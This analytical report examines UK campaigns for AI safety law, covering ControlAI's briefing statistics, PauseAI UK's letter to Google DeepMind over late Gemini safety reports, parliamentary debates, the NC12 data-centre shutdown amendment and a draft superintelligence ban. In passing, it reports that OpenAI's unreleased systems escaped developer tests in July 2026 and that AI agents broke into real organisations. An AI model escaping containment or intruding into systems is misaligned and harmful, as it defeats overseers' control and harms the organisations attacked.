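lgonza excludes two groups from the 48.5%: politicians who already supported the campaign before their meeting, and those who signed without one, whether by email or in person before the briefing began. This is sensible, because neither group shows that briefings persuade people. It also means that nobody can get the rate by dividing signatures by meetings.

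Going by the published figures, many signatures did not come from briefings. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different, uncommitted politician, a signing rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, but ControlAI had 125. The gap would be wider still because some meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff. Emails account for five to ten of the remaining signatures. Many of the other politicians may have signed because a colleague had, in which case the briefings would still have contributed indirectly.

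The rate also leaves out everyone who never agreed to meet. If a campaign writes to 1,000 members, 130 accept a briefing and 63 of those sign, its conversion rate is 48.5%, but only 6.3% of the members it approached have signed. Members who accept a 45-minute talk on AI risk are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI should not expect half of the remaining members to sign if it briefed them.

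In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she had met had signed, and by early 2026 the group was reporting about one in two. If both figures count people in the same way, roughly two-thirds of those briefed in between must have signed, unless some who had earlier refused changed their minds. Selection may explain some of the rise, since later recruits often came through introductions from supporters, who presumably recommended colleagues likely to agree. But the early meetings were also selective, because García Martínez began with members who were interested in AI. The pitch had also improved, and signing was less risky once others had signed.

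A campaign could tell these explanations apart fairly easily by recording how it obtained each meeting and comparing members who answered a cold email with those a colleague introduced. It could also choose at random which members to invite first, then compare signatures across everyone invited, including those who never replied.

lgonza calculates that each UK adviser gained about 31 signatories a year, counting 16 months from December 2024. The figure is about 25 if counted from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began. Either way, 160 meetings is roughly two a week between three people, so much of their work must be arranging meetings and following up.

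### What share of parliamentarians signed

lgonza writes that ControlAI has reached about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. If 125 people are 8.9% of a group, the group has about 1,400 members. That is close to the size of the two Westminster chambers alone, so the calculation appears to count devolved signatories without counting the legislatures they sit in.

The House of Commons has 650 seats, and UK Parliament's *Lords membership* showed 775 eligible peers in June 2026, for a Westminster total of 1,425. Before the May 2026 elections, the Scottish Parliament had 129 members, the Welsh Senedd 60 and the Northern Ireland Assembly 90, for a total of 279.

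| Signatories counted | Members in the legislatures counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 93 at Westminster | 1,425 | 6.5% |
| 32 in the devolved legislatures | 279 | 11.5% |
| 125 in all four legislatures | 1,704 | 7.3% |

For a campaign that wants an Act of Parliament, 6.5% is the most useful figure. It is also the closest to a success rate among everyone ControlAI approached, since Miotti says the group began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers. Recruiting has been easier in the devolved legislatures, but frontier AI law would almost certainly have to come from Westminster.

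Even 6.5% may be slightly too high. Most of the remaining hereditary peers, who sat in the Lords by inheritance, lost their seats on 29 April 2026, six days before the count. Eight of them appear on ControlAI's list of supporters. According to the House of Lords Library, the government announced life peerages on 12 May for four of the eight, including Viscount Camrose, which allowed them to return. The other four, Lord Bethell, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Inglewood and Lord Strathcarron, did not return. If the 93 include these four, the share at Westminster drops to about 6.2%.

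### What ControlAI has to disclose

Very little of this activity has to appear in a public record. A 2014 Act created a register of consultant lobbyists, which covers firms that clients pay to contact ministers or permanent secretaries (the civil servants who run departments). ControlAI's advisers do not have to register because they speak for their own employer. They also deal mainly with backbenchers and peers, and even consultants do not have to register to contact them.

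Departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside organisations. In the lists for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found about one AI-related meeting with ControlAI and at least 530 with the AI industry. MPs do not have to disclose whom they meet, so there is no official record to compare with the total ControlAI chose to publish.

AI companies benefit from the same gap, because an employee of Google or OpenAI who briefs an MP does not have to register either. Twelve AI organisations appear in the register through the consultants they hire, but it doesn't show whether ControlAI's 160 meetings with politicians were many more or far fewer than the companies held with the same people.

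Scotland has stricter rules. A 2016 Act requires in-house lobbyists to register when they lobby members of the Scottish Parliament face to face, including by video, although most organisations with fewer than ten full-time staff are exempt. A group that wants to repeat ControlAI's briefings in Edinburgh should check whether it is exempt before arranging any.

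## Using constituents and an open letter to press Google DeepMind

Most MPs feel they have to answer their constituents, whereas they can ignore an email from ControlAI's advisers without consequence. PauseAI UK builds its parliamentary work on that sense of obligation. In the summer of 2025, its volunteers emailed their own MPs, asking them to sign a letter to Sir Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, about missing safety information on the company's newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. PauseAI UK published the letter on 29 August with 60 parliamentary signatures, and its page now lists 63. The signatories asked one company to keep a promise rather than calling for a law, so the strength of their complaint depends on what Google had promised.

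### What Google agreed to in Seoul

Google made the promise at the AI Seoul Summit, which took place on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Some press reports of the letter wrongly date the summit to February 2024. On the summit's first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the first version of Google's framework to 17 May 2024, before the summit. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, names six signatories that had not published a framework.

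The dispute over Gemini concerns other parts of the text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. In paragraph I, the companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it. They should also consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent testers or their home governments. In paragraph VII, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they did this, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. In paragraph VIII, they agreed to "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks.

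This wording gave Google a lot of discretion. The commitments are voluntary, set no deadline for publishing test results and do not define deployment. A "home government" is that of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google, as *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) points out, that is the United States. Google could therefore keep a model from AISI until after release without clearly breaking paragraph I. Paragraph VIII is harder to get around, because a company may involve no government at all but then has to say so.

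Google had made a more specific promise at the White House in 2023, when it agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for every major release that went beyond the state of the art. But British politicians were in a better position to press Google on its Seoul commitments, because their government had co-hosted the summit there.

### Five weeks without the details

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, and within days offered it to all its hundreds of millions of free users. It published no safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that more information was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that there was no model card (the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests) because the release was experimental.

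The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Its safety section was brief, and *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in the card that a detailed technical report would not come until the 2.5 series was generally available. In a later edition, Google changed the card's name for the model from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". The April card therefore covered the model the public had been using since March, so it is hard to see why an experimental release had to go without a card.

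On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and a longer report in late June did not name them either.

PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused Google of breaking the spirit of paragraph I by publishing its first report almost a month late and leaving out external testing. It also accused Google of explicitly breaking paragraph VIII by not saying whether governments took part in the testing. The second accusation is much stronger. Fortune had asked Google directly whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes, and Google had not answered.

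### The requests and the people who signed

PauseAI first took the complaint to the street. On 30 June 2025 it gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office for what PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls its biggest protest up to then. The organisers expected more than 100 people. Their demands were the ones that parliamentarians would put to Hassabis two months later in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025):

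1. Define deployment clearly, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing safety evaluation reports on all future models.
3. State for each release which government agencies and independent groups are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

The letter does not include PauseAI's demand for a pause, so a politician who thinks a pause absurd can still sign it in the belief that companies should do what they say. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, signed on the ground that "Big Tech shouldn't be above the commitments they make". Besides the complaint about late documentation, signatories put their names to a letter that cites Hinton and Bengio for an estimate that advanced AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.

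The 63 signatories are 14 MPs, 22 members of the Lords (two of them bishops) and 27 members of the devolved legislatures. Four of the MPs were elected in 2024 for the Greens, four for Plaid Cymru, three for Labour, two for the Conservatives and one as an independent. Having so few signatories from the governing party limited the trouble the letter could cause ministers. Members of the Lords have no constituents to email them, so PauseAI UK presumably reached that third of its signatories some other way.

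### Google's answer

PauseAI UK gave the letter to TIME before publication, and the magazine got more information from Google than the signatories did. A spokesperson said that Google was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of its other outside testers.

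Without the detail about timing, readers could easily have thought the spokesperson meant that AISI had checked the model before launch. Testing after launch still has some value, since a developer can add safeguards later, but AISI cannot advise a company to hold back a model that millions of people already use. The problem began before Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before deployment had reportedly not provided it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

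Five months after the release, Google had answered the question Fortune asked in April, but it did so through a press officer rather than in a safety report. PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis.

### Whether Google was a fair target

Google's defenders can point out that the Seoul text set no date for a safety report, and that Google did publish one. Other developers did the same or worse. When TIME ran its story, xAI had released no safety report for Grok 4, launched in July. OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with its first card. OpenAI had also declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.

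Google has disclosed less about outside testing than Anthropic and OpenAI. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, shows that Anthropic and OpenAI both named AISI among the testers of their recent models. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro described external testing without naming the testers, and Meta reported no external testing for Llama 4.

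Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that the group was also concerned about other companies and had chosen Google because it was close by. British politicians have more influence over a company based in London than over one in California, and volunteers can protest outside its offices. This is a good reason for a British group to start with Google, but it doesn't show that Google behaved worst. The signatories went too far in writing that Google "would be among the first to abandon" the standards, given how little some other companies had published.

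### What changed with Gemini 3

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Google published safety results for its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, alongside the model in November 2025 rather than weeks later. This was a clear improvement, but the letter had asked for a timeline covering all future models, and publishing one report promptly does not commit Google to doing so again.

Google was slower to name its testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) identified the groups that tested the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks only as "third party evaluator(s)". They tested an earlier version, which Google considered similar enough to the final one for the results to apply. A few weeks later, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode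 as partners in testing Google's models, including Gemini 3. It gave no dates, so outsiders still cannot tell how long the testers had or whether they finished before the release.

There is no sign that Google accepted the letter's definition of deployment. Google says it assesses risks for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model, but it could still decide that an experimental release doesn't count as one.

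PauseAI UK claims one further change, which would matter most for safety. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before deployment. Isaac and Larter do not confirm this, writing only that Google has worked with AISI since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". Even if the claim is right, the letter may not have been the cause. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini, so it may have gone back to its usual practice, and journalists had been asking about the missing tests since April. The letter's clearest result is Google's admission to TIME, made when a reporter asked about the letter.

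### What the letter left unchanged in law

Google and PauseAI UK still disagree about whether the company broke the Seoul commitments, and nobody has the authority to settle the question because no regulator enforces them. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach to the commitments if they explained the change publicly. Google could therefore tell TIME that it had fully complied while acknowledging that AISI had received the model late, and it risked only bad publicity.

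The EU's code of practice shows that tighter wording is possible. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code also covers the access, information and time that evaluators should get. A British law could go further by defining deployment, setting a date for the report and naming AISI as a tester.

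When the companies signed the voluntary commitment in Seoul, Bengio said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Miller drew the same conclusion from the Gemini case and called for "real regulation". But an open letter can also work against that aim, because if Google publishes promptly and works more closely with AISI, ministers can cite this as proof that voluntary arrangements work. In December 2025 Google and AISI voluntarily agreed to extend their partnership from testing to joint research.

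### From Google to a liability law

PauseAI UK also screened a documentary in Parliament in October 2025 about SB 1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law. Two MPs, one peer and four or five staffers came. On 28 February 2026, it held a march with Pull the Plug from OpenAI's London office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. PauseAI counted over 300 marchers. The organisers criticised the government for producing no legislation on AI safety, "not even a consultation".

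By June 2026 the group was asking for a specific law, in an open letter that called on the prime minister to make AI companies legally responsible when their models enable critical harms, such as cyber attacks on national infrastructure. PauseAI UK (2026) argues that those who profit from creating a catastrophic risk should bear responsibility when the catastrophe happens. It cites the case of a person who used commercially available AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal the data of "195 million citizens". Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the figure probably counts records.

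Liability would give companies a reason to test thoroughly without requiring Parliament to choose the tests. It has a weakness for a group worried about extinction, because courts award damages after the harm. Victims would also have to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model. But PauseAI UK considers a liability law the most useful one that Britain could realistically pass in the short term, and it would bind every developer it covered, including those that did not sign the Seoul commitments.

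On 23 June volunteers went to Parliament to ask their MPs to sign the letter to the prime minister. PauseAI UK told them to book meetings by email, using a tool much like ControlAI's. Anyone who got no reply could turn up and fill in a green card, a request for an immediate meeting that staff send to the MP in the chamber. The event page showed 12 people registered. Starmer had announced his resignation on 22 June, which was unlucky timing for the letter.

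*Possible mistake EAs are making*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, is an account by a participant from Oxford who had never written to an MP before and found the prospect daunting. PauseAI UK supplied a draft email, a policy briefing and directions to the right entrance. Three constituents expected about ten minutes with their MP and got 45, the length of a typical ControlAI briefing. The MP, whom Miller identified as Anneliese Dodds, had not yet read the letter and made no commitment, but she signed it later. Dodds is one of ControlAI's best-known signatories, so she may not have needed much persuading.

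The meeting shows how constituents can complement professional advisers. They can ask for an MP's time as voters, and when several do, the MP learns that the issue matters locally, which a visiting expert cannot demonstrate. They are less suited to settling the details of a law. According to the author, the MP often had different concerns from the constituents. An adviser who had held many such meetings would probably have been better prepared.

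PauseAI UK is still far too small to do this across the country. It says about 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 reliably take part in events and activities. Even if each of those 100 lived in a different constituency, about 550 of the 650 MPs would have none. The group hopes eventually to have 20 in every constituency, or 13,000 in all. In 2026 it was spending about £100,000 a year, and it said in an appeal for donations that it had only enough money for about three more months at its minimum level of spending.

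## Turning supporters into debates and amendments

A minister can ignore a list of signatures but has to respond when a member uses one of Parliament's procedures to demand an answer. Between December 2025 and November 2026, supporters of the AI safety campaigns tried most of these procedures, from ten minutes of questions in the Lords to an amendment on shutting down data centres, which was the only attempt that could have changed the law.

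### Ten minutes of questions

An oral question in the Lords takes the least work. A peer submits a short question in advance, a minister answers it in the chamber, and other peers have about ten minutes for follow-up questions that the minister has not seen. The minister has to reply, but does not have to say yes or no.

Lord Hunt asked a question about superintelligent AI on 26 January 2026. According to the transcript on Westminster Brief, Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. Hunt urged her to start talks with other countries about safety controls, and five more peers then asked questions. Four of the six questioners have signed ControlAI's statement: Hunt, Lord Clement-Jones, Viscount Camrose and Lord Browne. None of them mentioned a campaign, though Hunt thanked ControlAI three days later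 when he opened his debate on a moratorium.

The follow-up questions were the most useful part. Clement-Jones asked how the government could claim to take superintelligence seriously when it had not even published the consultation it had promised. Lloyd said she would keep peers updated "should and when" there was one, much as she had told Lord Holmes in November. Browne asked her to assure the House that existing regulatory structures were adequate. Lloyd agreed that regulators needed the capacity and expertise to keep up with the technology and listed what the government was doing to help them, but she did not give the assurance, and campaigners can cite that omission.

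Supporters can't do much about a minister who talks about something else. Baroness Harding asked twice in January for an inquiry into the ethics of advanced AI, modelled on Baroness Warnock's committee. The first time, the minister did not respond to the idea. The second time, another minister, Lloyd, praised AISI's research without saying whether the government would consider an inquiry.

Peers also have to compete for each slot. In October 2026 the Labour peer Lord Nagaraju asked whether the Lords might try out a regular session on AI, given how fast the technology was developing. According to the reply on UK Parliament's website, the committee responsible for procedure had no plans for one because peers could already use topical, urgent and written questions.

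### Lord Fairfax's short debate

In a question for short debate, a peer makes a speech, others join in, and a minister replies. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative who signed ControlAI's statement, secured one on 8 January 2026. It lasted 52 minutes and took place in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and does not vote.

Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These requests go well beyond the statement he had signed, which asks only for binding regulation.

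Eleven other peers spoke before the minister, and at least three of them (Camrose, Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron) are also signatories. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, credited briefings from ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that nobody was close to a technical solution. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, did not mention the group but made a point that ControlAI also makes, that modern AI systems are grown and not built piece by piece. So many speakers quoted the same worried scientists and executives that Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, said she could drop some of her own quotations. The briefings had clearly got ControlAI's arguments into the official record, but because speakers repeated the same arguments, the minister could answer them together.

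Some speakers had other concerns. Baroness Bennett, a Green, said there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and that a growing number of experts doubted that language models would ever lead to it. Kidron spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Camrose, speaking last for the Conservatives, asked for an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better global co-ordination. He had signed the demand for binding regulation but did not repeat it in his speech.

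Lord Leong, a government whip, accepted none of Fairfax's three requests in his reply, although he said the government was preparing for the possibility of rapid progress. Clement-Jones then interrupted to ask whether the government was giving AI developers "a free pass" by regulating only the way people use their systems. Leong answered that AI has several layers, from infrastructure to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He later said that, in his personal view, one bill covering everything would be very difficult to write. He revealed more about the government's thinking in these two remarks than in his prepared speech.

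Leong also promised to write to peers whose questions he had not answered and to put a copy of his reply in the Lords Library. A letter like this can be more useful to a campaign than the speech, because officials have had time to draft a precise answer. But Fairfax can no longer follow it up in the Lords, since he lost his hereditary seat in April.

### Iqbal Mohamed's debate in Westminster Hall

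MPs can also hold Westminster Hall debates, which take place in a second debating room. A minister has to reply to each debate, but MPs cannot vote on the subject. The motion is only that the House "has considered" the subject, so MPs who agree to it are not asking the government to do anything.

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, led a 90-minute parliamentary debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. He began by thanking several people for their help, including Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI, and encouraged every MP to read PauseAI's briefing, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The record does not link ControlAI to his opening speech, but Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, remarked that she could see people from the group in the public gallery. Mohamed does not appear on ControlAI's published list of supporters, which includes no MP elected as an independent.

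He asked the government to bring forward an AI bill urgently, with all parties involved, and suggested a select committee devoted to AI. Twelve other backbenchers spoke, each limited to three minutes. At least two of them, Anneliese Dodds and Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, are ControlAI signatories. Dodds asked for a timetable for the bill and asked whether it would make developers evaluate frontier models before release. Lake wanted Britain to convene the major AI powers and seek a global ban on superintelligence until people can understand and control it.

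Most of the other MPs spoke about other problems. Jim Shannon described scammers who clone the voices of relatives, and Chris Evans defended novelists whose work AI companies use without permission. Mark Sewards explained why he had shut down an AI replica of himself that he had built to answer constituents. The broad title "AI safety" attracted many MPs, but it also gave the minister a wide choice of points to answer.

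Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, endorsed the caution of the Liberal Democrat Martin Wrigley, who had compared regulating AI as a technology to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Narayan told Dodds that the government did not speculate on legislation. When Emily Darlington tried to interrupt, he said he had only about two minutes left and would talk to her outside. He did promise to look further at health advice from chatbots and at standards for AI that translates into British Sign Language, but neither had much to do with the loss of control that Mohamed had warned about.

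Narayan also said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use. Leong and Lloyd had said almost the same in January, less than seven weeks earlier. Ministers in these debates present a position the government has already agreed, and a junior minister can't change it during a debate, however many members attend.

The Conservative front bench gave the campaigners little help. Ben Spencer criticised the government's inconsistency about an AI bill, but he called it "naive at best" to think that hostile states would observe international protocols on AI. Supporters of the global prohibition that Lake described have to answer that objection. The Liberal Democrat spokesperson, Victoria Collins, was more supportive and asked when the AI bill would arrive.

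### Ben Lake's debate in the Commons chamber

A debate in the main chamber is harder to get. The Backbench Business Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, allocates a limited amount of debating time, and applicants have to show that members of several parties want to take part. MPs may be able to vote at the end if the motion calls for something specific. Losing such a vote embarrasses the government but does not force it to change its policy.

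Two Welsh news reports give different dates for Lake's debate. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) said on 26 October that it would take place that evening. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) announced it for 19 November and described it as the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. If it was the first, no such debate took place in the chamber in October, and Lake's was most likely postponed. It may also be the debate on advanced AI that, according to lgonza, the committee had approved for Westminster Hall by May, although neither news report connects the two.

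Lake planned to ask the government to restrict the development of "runaway machine intelligence", introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems, and use its G20 presidency to lead international co-operation. Davies published the article on the morning of 19 November, so it shows what Lake intended to say, but not who else spoke or how the minister replied. The article does not mention a campaign, but Lake's connection to the campaigns is clear enough, since he had signed ControlAI's statement and PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind.

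He had also co-sponsored an amendment on AI emergencies, which MPs debated in the chamber in June. Lake's debate was therefore at most the first in the chamber devoted to regulating advanced AI.

### What amendment NC12 would have done

Amending a government bill is the most demanding of these routes, because a member needs legal text and a suitable bill to attach it to. But a government bill, unlike a backbencher's own, will almost certainly become law, as Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill 2024-26* explains. Alex Sobel has tried both amending a government bill and introducing his own. Stan reports that the government has said Sobel's later bill to ban superintelligence is not the right approach.

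The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect computer networks in services such as energy, health and drinking water. On 18 March 2026 Sobel tabled new clause 12 (NC12), which he had drafted with ControlAI's input. Amendments have to be relevant to the bill, which probably explains why NC12 is about data centres and damaged networks and places no duties on companies for developing frontier models.

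Sobel (2026), in *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, proposed "last-resort powers" for an "AI security or operational emergency". The secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions held at once:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a network or information system covered by the bill.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
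3. The problem carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The secretary of state could then order the shutdown of the AI system or the whole data centre. Operators would have to install the equipment needed to carry out such an order, maintain a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. They would commit an offence if they did not. After a shutdown, they could not resume operations until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

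This test would exclude some of the cases that worry ControlAI most. A minister could not act on alarming laboratory results alone, because the test requires that a network has already been compromised. NC12 also counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the UK, or the providers of essential services, have access to it, so it might not cover an unreleased model that escaped from its developer's tests, as OpenAI's systems did in July 2026. A British minister could also enforce a shutdown only in Britain, and the company could keep running the same model abroad.

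Using the power to shut down a data centre could also cause some of the disruption that NC12 is meant to prevent, especially if hospitals or banks relied on the same building. In his speech on the bill, Sobel described data centres as housing the equipment behind almost all digital activity. Being able to switch off a single AI system instead reduces the risk of disruption, as long as the operator can separate that system from everything else.

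NC12 would require the secretary of state, within seven days of a shutdown order, to give Parliament the reasons and take steps to arrange a debate in each House. If officials closed premises or turned off systems because an operator was breaking the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

But under NC12, regulations "may" give the secretary of state the shutdown power, so ministers could have accepted the clause and never written the regulations. Their firmest obligation was to report to Parliament every six months on what had caused, or might cause, an AI emergency. Each report would have had to consider the development of superintelligent AI, which NC12 describes in exactly the same words as ControlAI's Canadian campaign statement. For a group that wants ministers to take superintelligence seriously, these reports would have been a real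 gain, even if ministers never used the shutdown power.

### The co-sponsors

Eleven MPs added their names to Sobel's. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Plaid Cymru's Lake, and Mohamed, an independent. McDonnell, Swayne and Lake had signed ControlAI's statement.

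Four of the eleven had taken part in the Westminster Hall debate three months earlier. Mohamed, Lake and Duncan-Jordan spoke, and Butler chaired. They might well have agreed to co-sponsor NC12 without the debate, but a debate is a good place to find out which members care about a subject and what they want. Mohamed co-sponsored NC12 without having signed the campaign's statement, which shows that a campaign can find sponsors beyond its signatories.

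### A debate without a vote

By early June the Commons had not yet considered NC12. Tabling an amendment only puts it on a list, and the Speaker then decides which amendments the House will debate. lgonza was therefore premature in writing that the tabling was the first time Parliament had "considered" binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk.

MPs debated NC12 on 16 June 2026 as one of dozens of amendments discussed together, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel waited about two hours to speak, then told MPs that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them.

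MPs did not vote on NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which the government defeated:

| Amendment | What it would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clause 13 | Require a strategy on foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology | 77 | 255 |
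| New clause 14 | Require a register of states that threaten UK cyber security | 151 | 258 |
| Amendment 3 | Stop data-sharing with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | 162 | 246 |

The bill then passed its final Commons stage without a vote. When MPs debate a group of amendments together, only the leading one is formally before the House, and the sponsor of any other has to move it later to get a decision. NC12 was not the leading amendment, and Sobel most likely never moved it. In that case, he had nothing to withdraw, and the House neither accepted nor rejected it.

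He would almost certainly have lost a vote on NC12. New clause 13, which Collins said had support from across the House, lost by 178 votes. Even if all 44 MPs on ControlAI's list had voted for NC12, the MPs who voted with the government that day would have outnumbered them more than five to one. The Labour co-sponsors would have had to defy their whips to support it, and ministers could have said afterwards that the Commons had rejected a shutdown power. But without a vote, no MP had to oppose the idea openly, so the campaign did not learn how many would have supported it.

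### The bill in the Lords

In a July debate, the government defended the bill's limited scope. "We regulate only where we must", its spokesperson said, according to Westminster Brief. That reasoning would count against almost any addition. In January a minister had told MPs that the bill was for sectors where a network failure poses an "imminent threat to life". Supporters of NC12 could reply that its emergency test deals with threats of that kind.

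By the autumn the government was more open to changes. In a written statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". His examples were the reporting of near misses and better ways to learn from AI incidents. He also said the government was starting to plan its response to AI agents that cause serious harm.

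Narayan did not mention NC12, ControlAI or a shutdown power, though his statement sounds like progress for the campaign. His examples are closer to amendment 6, also from the June debate, which would have given AISI technical information within 72 hours about reported incidents in which machine learning played a material part. His statement also came after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real organisations. Those break-ins probably explain the change better than NC12, which never reached a vote. NC12 may still have helped a little by giving officials a worked example of emergency powers to consult once events had made the subject urgent.

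Narayan promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians while the bill was in the Lords. It is unclear whether a peer has tabled NC12 again, but the Lords is the better place to try because no party has a majority there and ControlAI's list includes 44 peers. If the Lords added the clause, the bill would return to the Commons and the government would have to persuade MPs to remove it.

Kidron, one of those peers, has experience of this from 2025, when she wanted AI companies to be more open about their use of copyrighted work. The two Houses sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth in what Evans, speaking in the December debate, called "historic ping-pong". The Commons prevailed and the bill became law without the duty she wanted, but ministers had to defend their position in public every time the bill came back.

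## Drafting a bill to ban superintelligence

NC12 had to fit inside a government bill about computer networks, so it could not ban building dangerous AI systems. ControlAI needed a separate bill to propose such a ban. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote one with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September 2026.

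UK Parliament's official calendar, *What's on* (2026), lists the bill as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. ControlAI's draft and several news reports call it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

An MP can introduce a private member's bill with only a title and a short summary, according to Parallel Parliament, so the best guide to the contents of Sobel's bill is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft of 42 sections. ControlAI published the draft before Sobel introduced the bill, so some clauses may have changed. The definition of superintelligence probably stayed the same, since the version in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, written after Sobel's speech, differs from the draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities".

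### Defining superintelligence by what it could do to the state

ControlAI's draft bill covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" any of four human authorities in their work: the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. The draft doesn't refer to the system's own intelligence, whereas most definitions of superintelligence compare a machine with human minds.

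The draft bill avoids the argument Baroness Lloyd had raised in the Lords over what superintelligence is. Its test would be whether a machine could overpower or get round the state, not whether it was cleverer than a person.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, uses a broader definition. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", which is closer to ControlAI's test. A model that outperformed professors in most subjects but posed no threat to the police or army would be illegal under the American bill and legal under the British one. The British bill would probably also ban a program that could only disable military communications,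 which few people would call superintelligent, while the American bill probably would not.

The word "can" makes the British definition difficult to apply. A system qualifies because of what it is able to do, even if it has never done it, and nobody can safely test this ability by letting the system try.

### Two invented cases

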